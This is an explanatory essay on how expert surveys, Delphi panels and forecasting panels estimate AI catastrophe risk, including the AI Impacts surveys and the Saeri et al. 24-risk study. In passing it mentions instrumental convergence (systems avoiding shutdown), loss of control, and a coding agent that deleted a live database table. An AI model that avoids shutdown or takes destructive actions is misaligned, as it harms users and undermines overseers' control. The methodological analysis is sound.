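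The way a survey asks about dates also affects the answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. People tend to give later dates when the question fixes the years. If someone answers 5%, 15% and 35% to the fixed-year question, they haven't named a year for a 50% chance, so analysts have to estimate that year by extending a curve beyond the 40-year mark.

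The published dates combine responses from both halves of the sample. The analysts fitted a curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, a year that individual respondents may not have named. The method of summarising responses can affect the result as much as the wording of the question. In 2016 the median respondent expected an even chance of full automation of labour in 100 years, while the averaged curves gave about 120 years.

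The catastrophe questions have three main versions, which Grace assigns at random. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer in 2023 was 5%. The second version adds "within the next 100 years" and also had a median of 5%. The third asks about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

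The third result makes no sense as a probability. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome from all causes. Yet its median was twice as high, and the same thing happened in 2022. Describing how a disaster would happen may make it easier to imagine. AI Impacts correctly argues that the finding of at least 5% is robust, because every version of the question produced at least that figure. But the exact figure varied between versions, so a minister should not treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

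The way the question is asked may have a much larger effect. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, this has been observed only once, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her reply is plausible, but it has yet to be tested on AI researchers, which would be easy to do. Until then, it remains possible that many respondents use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

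Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the survey questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them are asked from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so the answers are conditional probabilities. If someone gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome once such machines exist, but only a 50% chance that they ever will, the overall chance of such an outcome from these machines is 2.5%. Dietterich's objection is a good reason not to quote these answers without the condition. It applies less to the general extinction question, which does not include that assumption.

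The outcome is also vague. "Extinction or disempowerment" covers both everyone dying and people surviving without power over their future. Grace says some evidence suggests that respondents put only a small share of the probability on literal extinction. A headline that reports the figure as the chance of extinction therefore overstates what they said.

Portfolio mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can think a catastrophe has a small chance of happening, and is worth guarding against, while worrying more about other things. An adviser can use the AI Impacts figures to tell a minister how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, and the 3% figure to tell them whether it is what most researchers worry about.

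### Why the median and the mean differ

In the newest edition, the median answer to the general extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Most answers were low, but a minority were very high, which raised the mean without moving the median.

Suppose that eleven researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 1, 2, **5**, 10, 10, 20, 50, 80

The median is 5% and the mean is 179/11, or about 16%, both close to the real figures for 2023. If the researcher who said 5% now says 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises by less than half a percentage point.

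A similar effect probably explains much of the apparent jump between the last two editions. The median for the general question doubled, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so few answers lie between 5% and 10%, and a small shift can move the median from one to the other. Portfolio combines the three versions of the extinction question in the newest edition and finds that 51% of 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more. Random sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the true share could easily be just under half. The change was modest, and it would be misleading to report that researchers have doubled their estimate of the risk.

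Medians can also fail to add up to 100%. A 2016 survey asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, which total only 80%. The total falls short because some people gave one outcome far more than the typical respondent did, and medians don't reflect the size of those answers. Means would have added up to 100%, but they would have made the typical respondent look more worried about extremely bad outcomes than they were.

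Neither the mean nor the median shows both how concerned respondents are and how much they disagree. An adviser can show both by quoting the median alongside the share of respondents who gave at least a stated probability. In the newest edition, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

### People who did not reply

Nine out of ten researchers invited to the newest edition did not respond. If we knew nothing about their views, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. That range is too wide to be useful, so the survey's usefulness depends on whether the people who replied resemble those who did not.

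Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of over 4,000 researchers had a response rate of 4%. A low response rate causes non-response bias only when the decision to reply is connected with the answer a person would have given. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) commented that many AI researchers do not seem very worried about AI risk, and that they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

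Grace has checked for non-response bias more thoroughly than most survey organisers do. In 2023, 95% of people who answered any question reached the final page, so few quit when the extinction questions appeared. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only one of those mentioned extinction. Her team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, which limits their effect on the results. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower participation reduced the survey's overall estimate.

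Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so activists rushing to fill in the survey cannot explain the figure.

This check shows that the median does not depend on an excess of worried people, but it cannot detect a shortage of researchers who have thought about the risk, find it absurd and refuse to answer. Dietterich read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. Twelve of the people who declined the 2024 survey explained why, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. In the other direction, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are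 optimistic about what the field can achieve, and such people would give earlier dates.

The surveys' medians could be too high if sceptics were less likely to respond. After a tiny informal poll, Grace considered whether about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks this unlikely. A fairly harsh assumption is that all of them would have put the risk at zero. In 2023 they would have made up 8.5% of everyone invited, and adding them would move the median to roughly the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which Grace reports was still 5%. In the newest edition, the same correction would reduce the share of respondents putting the risk at 10% or more from 51% to about 46%, so the median would fall below the reported 10%.

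Stronger assumptions about who replied lower the estimate more. If researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share in the newest edition is 34%, not 51%. For the true share to be 5%, they would have to be about 20 times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe given such a vague invitation. Advisers can therefore reasonably tell a minister that a substantial minority of researchers at leading AI venues, and possibly a majority, saw a serious chance of catastrophe in late 2024. Organisers could narrow the range by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random and paying them far more than $50 to answer. Grace suggests something similar.

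### Asking why experts disagree and what they would do

The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers disagree but provide little information about why. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to the arguments. He found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Despite this split, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

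Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so familiarity may be a result of concern as well as a cause. His survey measured respondents only once, so it cannot separate the two. A minister should not conclude from it that the sceptics would change their minds if they did the reading.

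Interviews can bring out reasons that a questionnaire misses. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, conference authors outside those organisations will know less and less about the systems that matter most, and surveys of them will become a weaker guide. A sample of 25 is too small to estimate what share of the field agrees, but the interviewees' reasons may still help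 an adviser understand a disagreement.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about 27 measures for reducing risk, answered by 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the specialists agreed that each of these was effective in all four risk areas covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination.

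That survey, from December 2024, also records past opinion, but it states its thresholds, so its claim of agreement is easy to judge. When support is just above 60%, nearly four in ten specialists may doubt a measure or have no view. Even if all 76 had rated every measure and had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 points, too wide to reliably distinguish 60% support from 55%. Approval ratings also don't show a government what a measure would cost, or whether an expert would still support it if it ruled out another one.

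## Delphi panels, in which experts revise their answers

The researchers whom Grace surveyed each answered once, without seeing their colleagues' answers. In a Delphi study, experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues used this method in late 2025 to question 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Their headline finding is that 18 of these risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This finding is an average about which the panellists disagreed widely, though an adviser could easily mistake it for their agreed view.

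### Why experts answer in rounds

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation that worked for the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an account of an early trial in which seven experts were asked to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions production by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires and did not discuss the question with one another. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest by the end.

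Each part of the procedure deals with a problem that arises when experts meet in person. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to back down without embarrassment. Feedback shows experts evidence and arguments they had not considered, and whether their own answer is unusual. They can then use what they have learned to revise their answers.

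It also removes what Saeri and colleagues call artificial disagreement, which comes from misread definitions or hasty reasoning. Two experts may give very different probabilities for "cyberattacks" only because one includes everyday online fraud. Once they read each other's reasons, they can correct the misunderstanding, and any remaining difference is more likely to be real.

### Whether revision improves accuracy

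Narrowing the range of answers is fairly easy and does not show that the answers have improved. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10 and four experts estimate it at 10, 12, 30 and 40, giving a mean of 23. The table shows what happens if some or all of them then move halfway towards that mean.

| Who moves | New answers | Range | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10, 12, 30, 40 | 30 | 23 |
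| Everyone | 16.5, 17.5, 26.5, 31.5 | 15 | 23 |
| Only the two who were far off | 10, 12, 26.5, 31.5 | 21.5 | 20 |
| Only the two who were nearly right | 16.5, 17.5, 30, 40 | 23.5 | 26 |

The experts' answers end up closer together no matter who changes theirs, but the mean becomes more accurate only if the least accurate experts change their answers most. Dalkey thought they would, because people who know little about a question have less reason to stick to their first answer.

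Experiments give some support for using Delphi panels. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 studies, and more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 of 8. However, many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so these results are a weak guide to how well specialists will forecast a new technology.

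There is also evidence that participants conform to the group. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told Delphi participants that the group had rated an item highly when the group had rated it poorly. The participants then raised their ratings of it. In a 1991 review of the method, Fred Woudenberg concluded that Delphi studies reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform.

The kind of feedback seems to affect how people revise their answers. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only the group's figures, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. A Delphi study is therefore more trustworthy if its organisers pass on reasons as well as numbers and report who changed their minds and why.

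### How the 272 experts took part

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through their own database of specialists, nominations by participants, a public form and professional networks. The first two channels produced 163 completed surveys from 826 tracked invitations. About 109 of the 272 participants (40%) therefore came through the other two, which have no known response rate.

The panellists came from 37 countries, but of the 211 who gave a region, 167 (79%) were in North America or Europe, 3 were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and 2 were in Africa. Of the 227 who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at companies that build the most advanced AI. The panel therefore mostly reflects the views of Western researchers and includes few people with inside knowledge of the newest systems.

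Each expert chose which of the 24 risks, taken from the AI Risk Repository, they knew enough about to rate, so a privacy specialist did not have to guess about bioweapons. The number who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Because a different group rated each risk, a gap between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them.

To rate severity, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For example, an expert might assign 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points. That expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 gives a mean severity of

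(10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 15 × 5) / 100 = 3.15

The experts did this twice for each risk, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The experts also used separate five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how much responsibility each kind of actor had for addressing it.

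The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the team showed participants charts of the group's ratings, other experts' comments with the names removed, and AI-written summaries of those comments. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds, a good result for such a long questionnaire.

### What the study counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the top level on any of them. The top level includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, and harms that are hard to count, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" therefore includes outcomes in which nobody dies, though a minister who hears the phrase will probably think of mass death.

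The financial threshold is lower than it sounds. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, even if society were flourishing overall. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after six people tested the questionnaire, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

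The change did not remove the problem. One panellist wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably because $20 billion a year for five years makes $100 billion. On that reading, existing fraud is on course to count as a catastrophe. An expert who took the threshold to mean a single enormous event would have given a much lower probability, even with the same expectations about fraud.

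The higher threshold also left a gap in the scale. "Severe" financial losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion, and one expert asked where to put losses in between. The different kinds of harm may also not be equally grave. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The questionnaire also did not settle whether to count all the harm that AI will be involved in or only the harm it will add, so some experts may have estimated one and some the other. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results online, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may just have become associated with existing dangers because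 people now use it for almost everything. A panellist raised a similar question about a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. Should all the deaths count, or only those beyond what would have happened under the likely alternative?

### The panel's estimates

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

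| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | The same with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
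| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

False information has almost the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, but the experts gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe because they put more of their points for it on the middle levels of harm. An official planning for the worst case should look at the chance of catastrophe, while one concerned with the overall burden of harm might prefer mean severity.

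With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimate for environmental harm comes from at most 34 people.

Whether a risk is above or below 10% should not carry much weight. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference level, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a similar group of experts could well have produced a mean below 10%. The mean reached 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, but some of these may have reached it by chance.

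The figures also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) were the risks independent, but only 10% were all 18 figures describing the same events. The researchers did not ask for an overall probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, tells readers not to calculate one from these figures.

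### Where the panel reached consensus

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of experts being within one point of the median and more than 60% choosing the median itself. The table applies this definition to three imaginary panels of 100 experts, each with a median of 4.

| Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Within one point of the median | On the median | Consensus |
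|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 65 | 18 | 93% | 65% | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 95% | 50% | No |
| 8 | 15 | 55 | 22 | 92% | 55% | No |

Without the second condition, all three panels would pass. A panel split evenly between "moderately", "highly" and "extremely" vulnerable would also pass, though few people would call that a consensus.

The paper states its consensus rule inconsistently. The methods section requires more than 60% on the median, but the supplement requires more than 50%, which the panel with 55% would meet. The captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the 90% condition. An adviser should check any of these marks against the study's public data before citing it as evidence of agreement.

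The experts mostly agreed that AI users and members of the public affected by AI without using it were highly or extremely vulnerable. They agreed that companies providing computing power and data were only minimally vulnerable to most risks. They also agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI bore a high or primary responsibility for addressing most risks, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high responsibility ratings.

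Agreement was much more common at the ends of the scale. Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). This gap may be partly due to how medians work. A median of 5 requires at least half of the experts to choose 5, which is close to the 60% condition, whereas a median of 3 can occur even if few experts choose 3. Experts probably also find obvious cases easier to rate than middling ones.

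The remaining disagreements over whether a sector is vulnerable are mostly about facts, and better evidence could resolve them. Disagreement about responsibility is often about values. One panellist kept a low responsibility rating for regulators on fraud, arguing that holding them responsible for AI risks is like holding judges responsible for crimes. Data on fraud would not settle that disagreement, and ministers may reasonably feel that such questions are for them to decide.

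### The same mean from agreement and from division

Saeri and colleagues did not apply any consensus rule to severity because, they explain, the usual thresholds do not suit answers in which each expert spreads points over several levels. That is a fair reason not to use the 90% rule, but it means that nobody tested whether the panel agreed on the figures that made the headlines. Each of those figures is an average of the experts' answers.

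If all 100 members of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the mean is 20%, and an adviser can truthfully tell a minister that the experts agree. If 50 members say 0% and the other 50 say 40%, the mean is still 20%, but no member believes that figure. Half the panel thinks the government has nothing to prepare for, and the other half thinks the risk is twice the published figure.

The published intervals offer no obvious way to distinguish between these cases. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the panel's answers and seeing how much the mean varies. The intervals show how precisely the study measured the mean, so the interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities does not mean that most experts gave an answer in that range.

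It is possible to work backwards from the interval to the approximate spread of the answers. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities rated them, the standard deviation of their answers was roughly

(26.4 − 16.9) / 3.92 × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

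The imaginary panel split between 0% and 40% has a standard deviation of 20 points. The real experts were therefore more divided, provided at least 70 or so of them answered. In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" over how much probability to give to catastrophe.

The public summaries leave this out. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's results page, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. In MIT Sloan's press release, co-author Neil Thompson calls it "incredibly worrisome that experts are seeing a 10% probability" across so many areas. A few very high answers can raise a mean, as they did in Grace's survey, so many of the experts may have given probabilities below 10%.

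MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the same results, wrongly describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". The experts spread 100 points over all five levels rather than choosing one. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that about one expert in five expects dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the figure would be the same if every expert thought a catastrophe unlikely and gave it 21.5 points.

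The researchers could have avoided most of this confusion by publishing the median for each risk, along with the share of experts who gave at least 10%. Until someone calculates these figures from the data, an adviser should write "on average, the experts put the chance at 21.5%" and add that individual answers varied widely.

The question about each expert's top three concerns, which covered all 24 risks, shows more directly how divided the panel was. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence at scale (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received 12.5%. The leading risk received about twice that share, but almost three quarters of the experts left it out. A government could not cite expert agreement to justify putting one risk ahead of all the others.

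### How much the experts changed their answers

After three rounds, readers will want to know whether the experts moved closer together and what persuaded them. Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how far they had shifted since the first round. This is a serious omission, because readers cannot judge whether revision changed the estimates for better or worse, or at all.

The supplement prints some of the experts' written comments, and a few explain a change of mind. One panellist had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting, but moved to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. The panellist cited reasons such as the sensitivity of student records and the uneven quality of schools' IT. Another rated competitive dynamics as more severe after accepting that companies in a race might cut corners on safety.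 Both experts seem to have responded to arguments, which is the aim of the method.

Others kept to their own views. An expert on false information wrote "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating", and argued that every kind of actor was at least highly vulnerable. Another raised several ratings even though the rest of the panel had given low ones. These comments suggest that anonymity worked and that people did not feel obliged to follow the majority. But the team selected only three to five comments for each risk, based on clear and distinct reasoning. Someone who had quietly moved towards the average would have had little to write, so the selection probably makes the panel look more independent than it was.

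Some details of the procedure would have limited revision. The team filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but makes it hard to tell whether an expert who left an answer unchanged had reconsidered it or just clicked past it. The 58 people who did not complete all three rounds had fewer chances to change their answers. The supplement gives examples of feedback on vulnerability for the second and third rounds, but on severity only for the third. If that reflects what the experts saw, they had only one chance to revise the catastrophe estimates after seeing the group's answers.

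Experts who explained their ratings in comments could have had much more influence than those who only gave numbers. An example of the feedback in the supplement, on AI systems pursuing their own goals, includes 12 comments, although 125 experts had claimed knowledge of the subject. The AI-written summary above the comments may have had even more influence. One panellist quoted a line from it saying that some experts think AI lacks true goals, and replied with the case of a coding agent that had deleted a table from a live database. The exchange was useful, but the panellist was replying to an AI paraphrase even though the experts' own comments were available below it.

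### How far to rely on the estimates

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that, besides the bias from self-selection, asking experts only about their own subjects could raise the estimates, since many people choose a subject because it worries them. They also note that the panellists had no record of accurate forecasting, so nobody knows how well calibrated they are (how closely their probabilities match the frequency of events). Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, though for more extreme outcomes.

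The team kept the mitigation scenario vague because it feared that a detailed one would steer the answers, so experts imagined very different policies. One assumed that much of the reduction in risk would come from slowing AI progress. Another objected to the words "cost-effective" and wrote that nuclear operators do not economise on safety. A government therefore cannot use the drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities to estimate what any particular policy would achieve. The larger proportional drop for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, also does not show that races between developers are easier to deal with.

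Still, the design improves on earlier work. Most surveys had asked about the danger of AI as a whole, while this one put 24 risks on the same scale, with written definitions and a fixed five-year period. Experts could express uncertainty by spreading their points, and they had to consider moderate harm as well as disaster. Officials can learn from the experts' comments why someone might give a high or low figure, and can sometimes see that two people were answering different questions.

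These strengths make the study more useful for comparing risks than for estimating any one of them. If the whole panel was too pessimistic, all of its figures may be too high, but the order could still be roughly right. Even then, only large differences between risks are meaningful. The means for dangerous capabilities and false information are almost nine points apart, yet their intervals overlap slightly.

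The same problem affects the study's strongest policy claim. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing US guidelines on dam safety. Thompson draws the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields have records of past failures and tested models of how things break. The AI figures, as Saeri and colleagues note, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A minister who finds that belief alarming has good reason to ask for stronger safeguards, but should not present 10% as a measured failure rate that can be compared with the limit for a dam.

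## Forecasting panels and the weighting of expert judgement

The 272 experts in the Delphi study had no record of earlier forecasts, so nobody can tell whether their probabilities deserve trust. Forecasting panels try to build that record. Organisers ask a group of people what will happen by a set date, wait to see what happens, and score the answers. An adviser can then check the panel's accuracy, but only on questions whose dates have passed. For AI, those questions are mostly about test scores, and very few are about catastrophe.

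### Scoring a forecast

Unlike a survey question about whether AI will become dangerous, a forecasting question needs a date, a threshold and an agreed source, so that people who otherwise disagree will accept the same answer. Large questions usually have to be broken into smaller ones first. RAND, which ran its own forecasting platform from 2024 to 2026, gives the example of whether Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027. One smaller question within that is how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the war in Ukraine.

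Whether a forecast event counts as having happened depends on the exact wording of the question. In the spring of 2026, a panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A minister would probably have said that the event had happened, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because the models were already on the market.

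The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which the US meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a forecast with probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, asked forecasters when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts had given this outcome 8.6%, and superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accurate records, had given it 2.3%. Their scores on the question are:

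- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835
- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Both forecasts were very poor, but one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in 43 of the events given a 2.3% chance will happen.

The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the score they should expect is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating to sound decisive or moving towards 50% to sound prudent makes the expected score worse.

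Scoring forecasts by squared error barely separates good from bad estimates of rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% can expect to score only 0.009², or about 0.00008 points, worse than one who says 1%, so it would take an enormous number of questions to tell them apart. That tenfold difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding what to spend on prevention. Logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalises such errors more heavily, but no scoring rule helps with human extinction because nobody would be left to apply it.

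### Combining different answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of some event at 1%, 10% and 50%. An organiser who wants a single figure can choose between several averages, which give different results. For example, the mean is about 20% and the median is 10%.

| Method | Combined figure | If the lowest answer were 0.01% and not 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
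| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 2.2% |

To get the geometric mean, the organiser converts each probability to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, whose cube root is about 0.104. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.104 / 1.104, or 9.4%.

The mean makes sense if one of the experts understands the problem and we don't know which. The geometric mean suits experts who all interpret the same evidence with some error, because it averages how strong each of them judges that evidence to be. But a single answer close to zero can pull the geometric mean down sharply, and an answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. The median protects against extreme answers by ignoring how extreme they are, which is a drawback when an expert with an extreme answer knows something the others don't.

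Some form of averaging is nearly always better than picking one expert. On the 38 questions from the 2022 exercise that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but it did not beat an algorithm that simply extended existing trends. The safest course for an adviser is to report which average the organisers used, along with the lowest and highest answers.

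### Weighting experts by their record

All three averages give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the "classical model", which gives more weight to people who do well on questions to which the analysts know the answers and the experts don't. Scientists advising the authorities on Montserrat have used it since the 1990s to judge what the island's volcano would do next.

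For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 5% chance of being above the high value. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would have about 1 true answer below the low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value.

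Cooke measures the departure from this pattern as 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the expected share in each of the four intervals and *s* is the actual share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least this far by chance, which analysts read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. They also score informativeness, which is how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with the full range of plausible values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

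| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.974 | 0.105 |
| Informativeness | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Share of the weight | 82% | 18% |

The truth fell outside Expert B's ranges 6 times in 20, when it should have done so about twice. B's ranges are much narrower, which a minister might find more impressive, but B's poor calibration score outweighs that precision. Researchers still dispute how much the method improves on equal weights. Cooke and his colleagues report that it usually performs better on test questions held back from the weighting, while Robert Clemen found no clear advantage in a similar check in 2008.

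Some evidence supports selecting AI forecasting bots by their track records, which can cover hundreds of questions in a season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored only 0.26 points below professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. Specialists in AI risk have no comparable record by which to select them.

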